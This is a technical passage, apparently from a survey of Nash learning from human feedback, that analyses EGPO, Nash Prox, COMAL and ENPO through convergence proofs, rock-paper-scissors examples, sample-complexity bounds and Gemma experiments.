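The table shows the effect in rock-paper-scissors with the reference (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and β = 0.1. Both methods use a constant step size of 2.5. EGPO needs two sets of win rates per update, so each row shows both methods after the same number of sets.

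| Sets of win rates | EGPO policy (rock, paper, scissors) | KL(π*, policy), EGPO | Same, online mirror descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800, 0.100, 0.100 | 0.451 | 0.451 |
| 2 | 0.685, 0.259, 0.056 | 0.217 | 0.255 |
| 4 | 0.499, 0.435, 0.066 | 0.090 | 0.169 |
| 8 | 0.323, 0.504, 0.172 | 0.013 | 0.122 |
| 10 | 0.345, 0.440, 0.215 | 0.004 | 0.133 |
| 16 | 0.396, 0.420, 0.184 | 0.0002 | 0.070 |

Nash-MD, whose steps shrink, was still at 0.03 after 16 sets. Online mirror descent improves with a smaller step, but near the equilibrium even its best constant step removes only an eighth of the divergence per set. EGPO removes about 41 per cent per set at the step size in the table.

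The gap widens as β falls. With a uniform reference, online mirror descent converges near the equilibrium only for step sizes below 0.24 at β = 0.01 and below 0.024 at β = 0.001. The limit for EGPO is about 3.5 in both cases. Without a penalty, EGPO still converges near the equilibrium, whereas online mirror descent spirals outwards at every step size.

### How fast EGPO converges

Zhou and colleagues prove that, with exact win rates, EGPO converges linearly. After T updates,

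KL(π*, π_T) ≤ (1−ηβ)^T · KL(π*, π_0),

provided that η is at most 1/(β + 2N + 1), where N is the number of possible responses. They prove similar bounds for the duality gap and for the trial policies.

The condition on η makes the theorem's guarantee weak for text. In the game above, it limits the step to 0.14, and the bound then guarantees a divergence of 0.01 only after 269 updates. Five updates were enough at the much larger step in the table. With a million possible responses and β = 0.1, the theorem guarantees only that the divergence halves about every 14 million updates.

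The dependence on N comes from the proof, not the method. In *Accelerating Nash Learning from Human Feedback via Mirror Prox*, Tiapkin, Calandriello and colleagues (2025) analysed Nash Mirror Prox, which they presented as distinct from EGPO and faster when there are many responses. But its exact updates are the same as EGPO's after a change of notation. Their theorem allows any step size up to 1/(β + 1/2) when β is at most 1/2, regardless of the number of responses. In the game above, it guarantees a divergence of 0.01 after 35 updates.

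The two proofs differ in how they bound the effect of a change in the opponent. Zhou and colleagues allow win rates to change by up to N times the sum of absolute differences in the opponent's probabilities. The factor can be 1/2 instead of N, because every preference probability lies within 1/2 of an even chance. Using 1/2 in their proof gives the larger step limit.

With the sharper bound, we can say what the trial step gains in theory. At the largest step it allows, each EGPO update divides the bound on the divergence by 1 + 2β. For the single step without a trial, the guarantee in *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* divides it by at most 1 + 4β². The table gives the number of updates each needs for a tenfold reduction:

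| β | Single step | With a trial step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 59 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 5,758 | 117 |
| 0.001 | about 576,000 | 1,153 |

Each update with a trial step costs twice as much, which hardly matters at small β.

In practice, the learner has to estimate win rates from comparisons. Zhou and colleagues assume that each estimate has independent noise with mean zero. If each estimate is an average of k comparisons, the noise adds at most log(3N)/(kβ) to their theorem's bound on the divergence. With three responses, β = 0.1 and 100 comparisons per win rate, this term is 0.22, about half the divergence of the reference. Reducing it to 0.01 takes about 2,200 comparisons per win rate, in both parts of every update.

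This term doesn't shrink with the step size η, so the theorem probably understates how well the method works. Splitting the noise differently in the same proof gives an extra term proportional to η. Many small steps can therefore average out the noise, so estimating each win rate takes fewer comparisons.

### EGPO as a loss for language models

The updates above set the probability of every response directly. For a neural network, Zhou and colleagues rewrite them as gradient steps on a version of the IPO loss. It uses three responses. The first two, y and y', are the ones whose probabilities change, and the third, z, comes from the opponent. Let I(y, z) be 1 if a rater prefers y to z and 0 otherwise, and let ρ(y) again be log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). The loss is

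[ρ(y) − ρ(y') − (I(y, z) − I(y', z))/β]².

Online IPO compares y and y' with each other, whereas EGPO compares each with the opponent's response z. In rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1, take paper as y and rock as y', and count a draw as 1/2. The target for the difference in log-ratios is 5 if the opponent plays rock or paper and −10 if it plays scissors. At the regularised winner, (0.387, 0.424, 0.189), the average target is 2.17, which equals the difference between the log-ratios of paper and rock. The same holds for every pair of responses: at the regularised winner, the difference in log-ratios equals the average target. In Online IPO, individual pairs don't fit their targets, and the errors cancel only on average.

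The trial step samples z from the current policy. The real step samples z from the trial policy but computes the gradient at the original parameters. If y and y' come from a uniform distribution over all responses, and the policy has one parameter per response, a gradient step with learning rate ηβN/4 reproduces the EGPO update exactly. Uniform sampling matters because it moves every parameter in proportion to its own error. If y and y' came from the current policy, the parameters of rare responses would hardly move.

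This equivalence removes a gap between theory and practice. Each round of INPO is supposed to minimise its loss completely, but training stops after a limited number of gradient steps, and the resulting errors can accumulate. EGPO's theory describes a single gradient step, so there is no inner minimisation to complete. The equivalence is exact only for a policy with separate parameters for each response, because in a neural network a step for one response also changes the probabilities of others.

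Uniform sampling over texts would produce almost only gibberish. Zhou and colleagues approximate it by sampling from the current policy at temperature 2, restricted to the ten most likely tokens at each position. Temperature 2 halves the differences between log-probabilities, so two tokens with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. The distribution is still far from uniform and changes during training, so the convergence theorem doesn't cover it.

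This approximation affects the speed more than the target. The regularised winner fits every pair, so it remains a fixed point for any choice of pairs. It is the only fixed point if the pairs link all the responses. In offline IPO, by contrast, changing the distribution of the pairs changes the opponent and therefore the target.

### What the EGPO experiments measure

Zhou and colleagues first ran simulations with exact win rates and compared methods by their duality gap. EGPO converged linearly, as the theorem predicts, and its lead was largest at β = 0.01. At larger β, online mirror descent did about as well as EGPO. Nash-MD with a constant step levelled off at a positive gap, and Nash-MD-PG converged only when β was large. All methods used the same step size for a given β, so a method that works best with smaller steps was at a disadvantage.

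They then trained Gemma-2-2B on prompts from a safety dataset. A second copy of Gemma-2-2B, trained on public preference data, acted as the judge. Each method ran for ten epochs. The researchers kept the two checkpoints with the highest win rates against the starting model, and compared these checkpoints across methods. The last column is an average over the four pairings:

| Method | Win rate against starting model, better checkpoint | EGPO's win rate against the method |
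|---|---|---|
| Nash-MD-PG | 55.2% | 73.9% |
| Online IPO, second variant | 66.8% | 65.8% |
| Online mirror descent | 72.8% | 57.2% |
| Nash-MD | 72.9% | 54.7% |
| Magnetic Preference Optimization | 71.9% | 52.2% |
| EGPO | 77.4% | – |

EGPO won every pairing, though its four win rates against Magnetic Preference Optimization were only 50.6 to 53.1 per cent. The same judge labelled the training comparisons and scored the results, which is reasonable for testing how well each method solves the game but doesn't show whether people prefer the responses. Win rates also leave out the KL penalty, and the experiment didn't measure exploitability for the language models.

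Implementation seems to have mattered as much as the choice of algorithm. Nash-MD and Nash-MD-PG are versions of the same method, one using the new IPO-style loss and the other an existing software library. Nash-MD beat Nash-MD-PG about 71 per cent of the time, a wider margin than EGPO had over any method except Nash-MD-PG. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the loss, but the two versions also used different code.

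They also describe the judge's preferences as non-transitive. Their evidence is that Magnetic Preference Optimization beat Nash-MD directly despite a lower win rate against the starting model. This contradicts the Bradley–Terry model, in which a higher win rate against a common opponent implies a higher score. The win rates still put all seven models in a consistent order, with EGPO first and the starting model last, so there is no cycle.

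### The proximal-point method

The EGPO trial policy is a substitute for the learner's next policy. Ideally, each update would respond to the policy it produces, so the opponent would never be out of date. The proximal-point method, which dates from the 1970s, defines updates this way.

Each outer step of the method solves a new game. Both players pay the usual penalty, β times the KL divergence from the reference, and a second penalty, γ times the divergence from the previous policy π_k. The equilibrium of this game is the next policy, π_{k+1}. (Tiapkin and colleagues write β_target for γ and call the ratio β/γ the step size.) The two penalties are equivalent to a single penalty of weight β + γ towards a geometric mixture of the reference and π_k, so

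π_{k+1}(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/(β+γ)) · π_k(y)^(γ/(β+γ)) · exp(P(y ≻ π_{k+1})/(β+γ)).

A heavier penalty makes a game easier to solve. For example, repeated best responses converge if β + γ is above 1/2. EGPO performs only two of these best responses, starting from π_k, and then moves on to the next game. Its step size η corresponds to 1/(β+γ).

The second penalty doesn't change the final target, because it vanishes when the policy stops changing. If we set π_{k+1} = π_k in the equation above and cancel the common factor, we get the equilibrium equation of the original game. The fixed reference stays in every game, unlike in methods that replace it during training.

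A short argument shows that each outer step brings the policy closer to π*. Since π_{k+1} is its own best response in the new game, any policy π receives 1/2 − (β+γ)·KL(π, π_{k+1}) against it. Taking π* as that policy and writing out the second penalty gives

P_β(π* ≻ π_{k+1}) − γ·KL(π*, π_k) + γ·KL(π_{k+1}, π_k) = 1/2 − (β+γ)·KL(π*, π_{k+1}).

The first term is at least 1/2, because π* guarantees that payoff in the original game, and the third can't be negative. Therefore

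KL(π*, π_{k+1}) ≤ γ/(β+γ) · KL(π*, π_k).

A small γ gives faster progress per outer step but makes the game harder to solve. The next table shows the first outer step from the reference in rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.1, where the divergence starts at 0.451. In this step the previous policy is the reference, so the result is the regularised winner for a penalty of β + γ.

| γ | β + γ | Guaranteed reduction | Policy after one step | KL(π*, policy) |
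|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 50% | 0.518, 0.386, 0.096 | 0.055 |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 17% | 0.751, 0.184, 0.065 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 9% | 0.785, 0.140, 0.075 | 0.371 |

Real training can only solve each game approximately. Tiapkin and colleagues prove that

KL(π*, π_k) ≤ (1 + β/(2γ))^(−k) · KL(π*, π_0) + 2ε/β²,

where ε measures the error in solving each game. At an exact solution, every response has the same win rate once its penalties are subtracted, and √ε is half the largest remaining difference between responses. The requirement is strict for small β. Keeping the last term below 0.01 at β = 0.01 means that these values may differ by at most 0.0014.

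This outer loop also removes the minimum β required by the theorem for self-play gradients, because the theorem now applies to a game with penalty β + γ and the learner can choose γ. But for a policy with one parameter per response and β = 0.1, the γ used in the proof is above 10^13, which would take more than 10^14 outer steps. The result therefore shows that convergence is possible at small β, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the training time.

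### Nash Prox in practice

Nash Prox turns the outer loop into a small change to Online IPO. Besides the current policy and the reference, it keeps a target policy, which takes the place of π_k. As in Online IPO, the current policy produces both responses, and p records which one wins. The loss is

[ℓ(y) − ℓ(y') − (p − 1/2)/(β+γ)]²,

where ℓ(y) is a weighted average of two log-ratios:

ℓ(y) = [β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + γ·log(π(y)/π_target(y))]/(β+γ).

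Following the theory literally would mean training for a while with a fixed target and then copying the current parameters into it. Nash Prox instead moves the target a little after every gradient step:

new target parameters = (1−κ)·(old target parameters) + κ·(current parameters).

One outer step then corresponds to about 1/κ gradient steps. At κ = 0, the target stays fixed at the starting model, and the method is Online IPO with a penalty of β + γ. At κ = 1, the target is always the current policy, so the second log-ratio is zero at every step, and the method is Online IPO with a penalty of β. Values in between slow the policy's movement without changing where it should settle.

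Tiapkin and colleagues found that reducing κ during training helped, using the schedule κ_t = 1/(ct+1). With c = 0.3, κ falls from 1 at the start to 0.03 after 100 steps and 0.0013 after 2,500. The target then lags behind the current policy by a roughly constant fraction of the training so far, c/(1+c), which is 23 per cent here. The target can still catch up with a policy that has stopped changing, because the κ_t sum to infinity.

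Averaging parameters was a weakness of Nash-EMA, which used the averaged model as the opponent. It should do less harm in Nash Prox, where the opponent is always the current policy and the averaged model only slows changes to that policy. Storing the averaged model takes extra memory, but very little when training updates only small add-on modules.

### A synthetic game with exploitability measured

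Tiapkin and colleagues tested the method on a family of games with 100 responses. Four random numbers serve as the prompt and determine all the preference probabilities. Scores for individual responses can't represent these preferences. A small neural network takes the four numbers as input and outputs a policy, so it has to learn the equilibria of many games at once. The reference policy was uniform and β was 0.01. The researchers measured exploitability, averaged over 25 random seeds.

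Nash Prox, with γ = 10β and c = 0.3, reached lower exploitability than Online IPO, Online DPO, Nash-MD and EGPO, each with a tuned learning rate. Online DPO diverged, as one might expect, since its target is different. Exploitability sometimes rose during training for all the baselines. Moving the target gradually worked better than copying the parameters every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps. The shrinking κ did about as well as the best constant value and needed less careful tuning.

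EGPO's trial step wasn't enough to stabilise the network, although it works well when each response has its own parameter. In a separate test on rock-paper-scissors with β = 0.01, both EGPO and Nash Prox were steadier than Online IPO. EGPO did better at first, and Nash Prox did better later.

One possible reason is that networks train with small steps. The inward pull from a trial step is proportional to the square of the step size, so with small steps it almost disappears and EGPO behaves much like ordinary self-play. The target in Nash Prox reflects hundreds of past steps and can damp slower movements. Tiapkin and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and shared parameters could also be the cause.

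### Gemma-3-4B

The language-model test used Gemma-3-4B, which the researchers first trained on example conversations. This model was both the starting point and the reference. Each method then trained for one pass over about 80,200 prompts, updating only add-on modules, with a Gemma-2-2B preference model as the judge. A separate and larger model, Gemma-3-27B, compared the finished policies. The table gives the win rate of each row against each column:

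| | Starting model | Online DPO | Online IPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online DPO | 93.3% | – | 52.8% |
| Online IPO | 93.6% | 47.2% | – |
| Nash Prox | 94.3% | 53.4% | 56.3% |

The 99.9 per cent confidence intervals are about ±1 point against the starting model and ±1.7 points between the trained models, so Nash Prox's lead over the other two methods is larger than the noise in judging. The intervals don't account for variation between training runs. By the paper's formula, ±1.7 points implies about 13,000 usable judgements per pair of methods, but the paper lists only about 4,220 validation prompts. If several judgements came from the same prompt, they weren't independent, and the intervals may be too narrow.

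The judge saw each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped the pairs where the verdict changed, which were about 40 per cent of comparisons. Counting those as ties would give Nash Prox a win rate of about 52.1 per cent against Online DPO and 53.8 per cent against Online IPO.

Online DPO came second, which fits poorly with the argument that the choice of target matters. Its loss comes from the Bradley–Terry model, and it diverged in the synthetic game, yet here it beat Online IPO, which aims at the regularised winner. The preference model may have had few cycles on these prompts, so that the targets were close together, or differences in training may have outweighed differences between targets. Either way, the result gives no evidence that aiming at the regularised winner improves a language model by itself.

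Nash Prox's lead over Online IPO also doesn't isolate the effect of the second penalty. The researchers chose each method's settings by its win rate against the starting model, using the same 27B judge as in the final comparison. They tried 27 combinations for Nash Prox and nine for each baseline, because Nash Prox has an extra setting, c. The best β was 0.001 for Nash Prox and 0.01 for the other two methods, so the methods had different target policies. With γ = 10β, the total penalty in Nash Prox was 0.011, close to Online IPO's 0.01. The second penalty may therefore have allowed training with a smaller β, which would be an advantage, but a test at equal β would show its effect more clearly.

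The researchers didn't report exploitability for the language models, so the test can't show which policy came closest to its regularised winner. They also left out Nash-MD and EGPO because both needed too much compute. A Nash Prox run took about 11 hours on two GPUs, plus a third for the preference model, or roughly 33 GPU-hours. They estimated about a thousand GPU-hours each for Nash-MD and EGPO. EGPO's estimate is so high because the available program repeatedly moves the optimiser's data in and out of memory when it switches between the trial and real steps. That is a problem with the software more than with the method, and a better implementation could make it practical to compare EGPO and Nash Prox directly on a language model.

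## How many comparisons the learner needs

The convergence theorems for Nash-MD, EGPO and Nash Prox measure convergence in training steps, and assume that the learner knows the preference function or can draw unlimited comparisons. In practice the learner has to estimate the preference function from a limited number of comparisons, and if the estimate is wrong, even an exact solver returns the wrong policy. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) study this estimation problem separately in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*. They assume a solver that returns the regularised winner of any given preference function, and ask how many comparisons the learner needs.

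Estimating every pair separately is impractical. A prompt with 100 possible responses has 4,950 pairs, and comparing each pair 100 times takes 495,000 comparisons but still leaves a standard error of 0.05 in each estimate. The theorems therefore assume that the true preference function belongs to a known set of candidates, so that comparisons of some pairs give information about others. The number of comparisons needed then depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates.

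A preference function depends on two responses at once, but in one experiment a preference model reached similar or higher accuracy than a reward model without needing more data. Ye and colleagues trained both models from LLaMA3-8B on the same comparisons. The preference model was right on 94.8 per cent of reasoning tests and the reward model on 87.8 per cent, and they were within two points of each other on the three other categories.

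### Learning from a fixed set of comparisons

Offline learning uses only comparisons collected in advance. Suppose the data for rock-paper-scissors compare rock with paper many times but never include scissors. The learner finds that paper always beats rock, and fills in 1/2 for the missing comparisons. With the reference (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and β = 0.1, the regularised winner of this estimated game is (0.134, 0.573, 0.293). An opponent who always plays scissors beats this policy 72 per cent of the time. The policy's exploitability in the true game is 0.121, hardly better than the reference's 0.141. More comparisons of rock with paper would not help.

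A learner that maximises a reward needs data only on the best policy. In a game, a policy is judged by its result against the strongest opponent, so the data must also cover the regularised winner against every response an opponent might use. Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026) call this condition unilateral coverage in *Beyond Pessimism* and cite a proof that offline learning in two-player zero-sum games requires it.

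Ye and colleagues measure coverage by a coefficient C. For each opponent and candidate function, they divide the squared error in the regularised winner's win rate against that opponent by the average squared error on the data. C is the largest such ratio. Suppose the regularised winner always gives y, and the comparison of y with y' makes up one millionth of the data. If no other comparison is informative about this one, C is at least a million. C is infinite in the example without scissors.

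Their offline algorithm relies on pessimism. It finds the best-fitting preference function and keeps every candidate that fits nearly as well. It then judges each policy by its payoff against the worst combination of candidate and opponent. In the example, the worst case for a policy that mostly plays paper is that scissors beat paper, and for one that mostly plays scissors it is that scissors lose. This stops the learner from exploiting errors in a single estimate. With n comparisons and |P| candidates, the exploitability of the resulting policy is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

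4·√(2·C·log(|P|/δ)/n).

With a million candidates and 95 per cent confidence, the learner needs about 54,000·C comparisons to reach an exploitability of 0.1, and a hundred times as many to reach 0.01.

Ye and colleagues doubt that C is small for language models. They cite a training run in which responses became, on average, more than e^25 times as likely as under the starting model, and they measured a KL divergence of 456 between two sizes of Google's Gemma. These figures suggest poor coverage but don't prove it, since C depends on the preference model's errors. The preference model may be accurate on an unfamiliar text because that text resembles others in the data.

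### An opponent that explores

An online learner chooses which responses to compare instead of relying on a fixed dataset. In each round of Ye and colleagues' online algorithm, the main policy is the regularised winner under the current preference estimate. A second policy, the enhancer, explores by being the opponent against which the main policy's win rate is most uncertain. Uncertainty here is how much the candidate preference functions disagree about that win rate, relative to their disagreement on earlier data. Raters then compare responses from the two policies.

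The number of rounds needed depends on the eluder coefficient, which limits how often an estimate that fits the old comparisons can be badly wrong about new ones. If the number of rounds, T, is about twice this coefficient, 18T·log(2T|P|/δ)/ε² comparisons per round are enough for at least one of the policies to have an exploitability of at most ε. With 20 rounds, a million candidates (|P|) and 95 per cent confidence (δ = 0.05), a total of 14.8 million comparisons is enough to reach an exploitability of 0.1. This total is smaller than the offline bound only if C is above about 270.

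The practical version replaces the solver with self-play IPO and uses the best of four responses as the enhancer. After three rounds, a seven-billion-parameter model won 78 per cent of comparisons with an offline IPO model, and its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.7 per cent, compared with 9.4 per cent for the offline model. These results are stronger evidence for the benefit of fresh data than for that of exploration, because the experiment included no online method without the enhancer. The enhancer also selects the response the judge ranks highest, which may not be the one whose ranking is least certain.

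### Why the penalty saves comparisons

Both bounds fall only as 1/√n, as they would without a penalty. The penalty allows a faster rate. Let P̂ be the estimated preference function, π̂ its regularised winner, and b the best response to π̂ in the true game. Then

π̂(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P̂(y ≻ π̂)/β),
b(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(P(y ≻ π̂)/β).

If the estimated win rate of every response against π̂ is within ε of the truth, the exponents differ by at most ε/β. A standard inequality then limits KL(π̂, b) to half the square of that difference. Exploitability is β times this divergence, so

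exploitability(π̂) ≤ ε²/(2β).

At β = 0.1, an error of 0.1 causes a loss of at most 0.1²/0.2 = 0.05, and an error of 0.01 causes a loss of at most 0.01²/0.2 = 0.0005. Without a penalty, the limits are 0.1 and 0.01. Reducing the error tenfold takes about a hundred times as many comparisons, so with n comparisons the limit on the loss falls as 1/n with the penalty and as 1/√n without it.

The gain comes from the penalty's strong convexity, meaning that the penalty curves upwards at least as fast as a quadratic. A player's payoff is therefore rounded at its maximum, so a small departure from the best policy lowers the payoff by only about the square of the departure's size. For example, suppose 49 per cent of raters prefer y₁ to y₂ but the estimate is 51 per cent. The von Neumann winner of the estimated game always gives y₁ and has an exploitability of 0.01. With a uniform reference and β =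 0.1, the regularised winner gives y₁ a probability of 0.525 instead of the correct 0.475, and its exploitability is only 0.0005.

The squared bound improves on the ordinary one only when ε is below 2β. At β = 0.001, the best value for Nash Prox on Gemma-3-4B, the error must be below 0.002. If the learner estimated each win rate separately, that would take more than 60,000 comparisons per win rate.

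*Beyond Pessimism* turns this argument into an offline algorithm that fits the preference function by least squares and solves the resulting game, with no pessimism at all. Its bound on the duality gap is proportional to

(1/β + 1/β³)·C·log(|P|/δ)/n.

The third power of 1/β appears because the data need to be accurate only for comparisons with the true regularised winner, whereas the short derivation above needs accuracy against π̂. At β = 0.1 the factor in brackets is 1,010. Ignoring constant factors and differences in how the two papers define C, this bound, despite its faster rate, is smaller than that of Ye and colleagues only when n exceeds about a million times C·log(|P|/δ).

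The same paper also shows that if the learner runs T steps of self-play on the estimated game instead of solving it exactly, the bound gains a term proportional to 1/(β√T). More steps reduce that term but not the error from having too few comparisons.

Unilateral coverage is also hard to check, because it depends on the regularised winner, which is unknown. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization*, instead require data in which one player may use any response and the others follow the reference. A developer can check this condition in advance, but it multiplies the two-player bound by e^(2/β), about 500 million at β = 0.1. *Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* (2026) extends learning without pessimism to games with several successive moves.

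### Logarithmic regret

In online learning, regret is the sum of the duality gaps of the policies from all T rounds. The average gap falls as 1/√T if regret grows as √T, and almost as fast as 1/T if regret grows only as a power of log T.

Nayak, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Achieving Logarithmic Regret in KL-Regularized Zero-Sum Markov Games*, a paper from ICML 2026, proved the faster rate for zero-sum games with a KL penalty. Their algorithm, OMG, estimates the payoffs and solves the estimated game in each round. It then adds a bonus to each player's uncertain payoffs, computes that player's best response to the other's equilibrium policy, and samples a comparison between the two. The bonus makes poorly known responses attractive, so the algorithm tries them. Its regret is at most of order

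d²·log²(T/δ)/β,

where d is the number of features that describe a pair of responses. OMG also has a bound of order d√T·log(T/δ), which does not depend on β.

Ignoring logarithms, these bounds give about d²/(βε) or d²/ε² comparisons, whichever is smaller, to reach a duality gap of ε. At ε = 0.01, d²/ε² is 10,000·d², while d²/(βε) is 1,000·d² for β = 0.1 and 100,000·d² for β = 0.001. The penalty therefore gives no advantage in these bounds at the smaller β. The counts apply to the average of all the policies in the run, which has the same storage problem as fictitious play.

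The theorem assumes that payoffs are a linear function of known features, and that the noise in each observation is independent with mean zero. Features of pairs are an awkward assumption for text, since a language model gives a representation of each response separately. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, describe each response by its own list of d features, φ(y), and assume that

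P(y ≻ y') = μ(φ(y)ᵀ Θ φ(y')).

Here μ is a known increasing function, such as the logistic function, that turns its input into a probability. The unknown matrix Θ is skew-symmetric, so swapping the responses changes the sign of the input and the two probabilities sum to 1.

Two features are enough to produce a cycle. Suppose Θ has 0.8 in its upper right corner, −0.8 in its lower left and zeros elsewhere, and three responses are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. With the logistic function, each response then beats the next with probability 2/3, as in the three-rater cycle. If one feature is a score and the other is constant, the same matrix gives the Bradley–Terry model. A matrix of rank 2r combines r such patterns, so when r is small, preferences can be cyclic in only a few ways.

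In this model, Lee and colleagues prove that the loss is at most proportional to the squared estimation error for any strongly convex penalty. The fast rate therefore doesn't depend on the exponential formula for best responses under a KL penalty. It also holds for penalties such as Tsallis entropy, under which some responses can have zero probability.

The analysis covers two algorithms. Greedy sampling always uses the regularised winner of the current estimate, without a bonus, and has a regret bound of order d⁴·(log T)²/(β·c), where β is the penalty weight. Explore-then-commit first gathers data and then keeps one policy, with a regret bound of order √(rT/β)/c². The constant c, written C_min in the paper, measures how well the available responses cover all directions in feature space. Assuming that c is positive takes the place of deliberate exploration. The second bound grows faster with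 T but contains no power of d, which matters because d⁴ is 100 million for 100 features.

### ENPO

OMG and the algorithms of Ye and colleagues fit an explicit preference function and solve a game in every round. INPO avoids both steps by updating the policy directly from comparisons of the policy's own responses, but it may never sample a response it needs to learn from. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* proves that INPO can therefore need a number of comparisons exponential in 1/β.

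Suppose every rater prefers a response z to all others, and the reference produces z with probability e^(−1/(4β)). At β = 0.01, this is about one in 70 billion. The regularised winner raises the log-odds of z by 1/(2β), or 50, so it produces z almost every time. A policy that starts at the reference and learns only from its own samples needs about 70 billion samples to see z once. Until then, its exploitability stays near 1/4, because an opponent who always plays z has a win rate of 1, less a penalty of 1/4.

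The paper's theorem covers INPO with a constant batch size. At β = 0.01, there is a game in which, with probability at least one half, INPO makes no real progress during the first nine billion comparisons. At β = 0.0025, the default in the paper's experiments, the number is about 3 × 10^42. INPO still improved the language model in those experiments, so benchmark gains evidently don't depend on finding such rare responses.

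Exploratory Nash Preference Optimization (ENPO) adds an explorer policy to INPO. Each new pair contains one response from an earlier policy and one from the explorer. The algorithm estimates how often each stored response beats the current policy and uses these win rates in a loss like INPO's. An extra term rewards the new policy for giving high probability to recent samples of the previous one, which keeps the steps small.

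To choose the explorer, ENPO searches for an alternative policy that agrees with the current one on the pairs collected so far but disagrees elsewhere. Two policies disagree on a pair of responses when they give the pair different log-odds. The explorer is the sampling policy that makes this disagreement largest relative to the disagreement on the old pairs. If z has never appeared, a policy that makes z common can fit the old pairs as well as one that makes it rare. ENPO therefore selects an explorer that produces z, because samples of z would reveal the difference between the two policies.

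With this addition, regret grows as √T and the exponential factor disappears, and the algorithm needs neither a game solver nor a preference model. But it needs very many comparisons per round, because in round t it compares every stored response with t fresh samples. The hundredth round alone takes about a million comparisons, and the first hundred take 26 million. Since the total grows as the fourth power of T, halving the guaranteed loss takes about 256 times as many comparisons. The paper contains no attempt to optimise this schedule.

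A variant called BENPO has regret of order log(T)/β, but it again needs a preference model and a game solver. According to the paper, the result of Lee and colleagues still depends exponentially on 1/β under a KL penalty. The rate they state has no such factor, so the dependence would have to come from c or the hidden constants.

The practical version, DENPO, trains an adversary to approximate the explorer and uses about the same resources per round as INPO. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4 Turbo as the AlpacaEval judge, DENPO's best setting again came first, scoring 58.3 per cent, compared with 53.7 for INPO's best setting and 47.1 for XPO, an exploratory version of online DPO. On MT-Bench, DENPO, INPO and XPO scored 7.04, 6.99 and 6.91, and the gap between DENPO and INPO is within the variation between runs.

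These results are weak evidence about the effect of exploration alone. DENPO adds both the stabilising term and the adversary, and the stabilising term could explain why it tolerates larger steps than INPO. The judge during training was a reward model, so the experiment also doesn't test whether exploration helps when preferences are cyclic.

### What the theorems assume

Most of these bounds assume a finite set of candidate functions or policies and depend on its size. The proofs extend to infinite sets with a suitable measure of size, but neural networks are enormous by any such measure. A preference model with eight billion parameters of 16 bits each has 2^(128 billion) possible settings. For a set that large, the offline bound of Ye and colleagues guarantees an exploitability of 0.1 only with 280 trillion comparisons, even if C = 1. The preference model in the Nash-MD experiment learned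 useful preferences from 92,820 comparisons. These theorems don't explain why networks generalise so much better than their size suggests.

The candidates must also include the truth. For ENPO, the set of policies must contain the exact result of every mirror-descent step, except close to the regularised winner. The algorithms must also find the best member of the set, and choosing an explorer involves searching over all sampling policies and all alternatives. Gradient descent on a language model does not guarantee that either search will succeed.

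Independence may be the hardest assumption to satisfy with people. The theorems treat each comparison as an independent draw from the preference function, but a few raters often label a large dataset. If 40 raters each have fixed opinions and the population is evenly split, the standard error of a measured preference is 0.08, however many times each rater repeats the comparison. By the squared bound at β = 0.1, an error of that size can increase exploitability by up to 0.03. If a single model is the judge, more comparisons give a more precise estimate of that model's preferences but don't reduce any difference between them and people's preferences.

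## Other targets in the same preference game

Some researchers accept the preference game but target a different policy. Their simplest objection is to the penalty for departing from the reference policy. In rock-paper-scissors with a reference that mostly plays rock, the regularised winner at β = 0.1 loses 60 per cent of its games to an opponent who always plays paper. The raters' preferences are symmetric across the three responses, so this weakness comes entirely from the reference.

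### Moving the reference

In *COMAL*, Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2024) argue that a policy should win at least half the time against every other policy, which only a von Neumann winner does. They regard the penalty as an aid to stable training, and their algorithm uses it only in intermediate steps. COMAL first solves the penalised game with the starting model as the reference, then makes the solution the new reference and repeats.

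This is the proximal-point method behind Nash Prox with the fixed reference removed, so that the only penalty, of weight γ, is for leaving the previous policy. The argument from that method then gives, for any von Neumann winner w that the starting model can produce,

KL(w, π_{k+1}) ≤ KL(w, π_k) − KL(π_{k+1}, π_k).

Each round therefore brings the policy closer to w by at least the divergence between the new and old policies. The table shows three rounds in rock-paper-scissors with γ = 0.1. Round 1 produces the regularised winner at β = 0.1.

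| Round | Rock | Paper | Scissors | KL(w, policy) | Lowest win rate against a single response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.511 | 0.150 |
| 1 | 0.387 | 0.424 | 0.189 | 0.059 | 0.401 |
| 2 | 0.292 | 0.387 | 0.321 | 0.007 | 0.452 |
| 3 | 0.318 | 0.333 | 0.349 | 0.0007 | 0.492 |

Moving the reference after a single best response makes the policy spiral outwards in this game. COMAL avoids this by solving each penalised game before moving the reference.

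With two responses, each round adds (p − 1/2)/γ to the log-odds of y₁, so k rounds give the regularised winner with penalty γ/k. In this case, moving the reference is the same as gradually removing the penalty.

Liu and colleagues prove that the policy converges to a von Neumann winner, but the proof assumes that some von Neumann winner gives every response a positive probability. Every response must then tie with that winner. The assumption therefore excludes any game with a Condorcet winner, including the colour example, and any game in which all raters prefer one response to another. The inequality above holds without the assumption, so the method probably works more widely than the theorem guarantees.

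In a test game with three responses whose preferences form a cycle, COMAL reached the von Neumann winner, (4/11, 3/11, 4/11). Repeated IPO and DPO cycled. INPO settled at a different point, as expected, because its target is the regularised winner.

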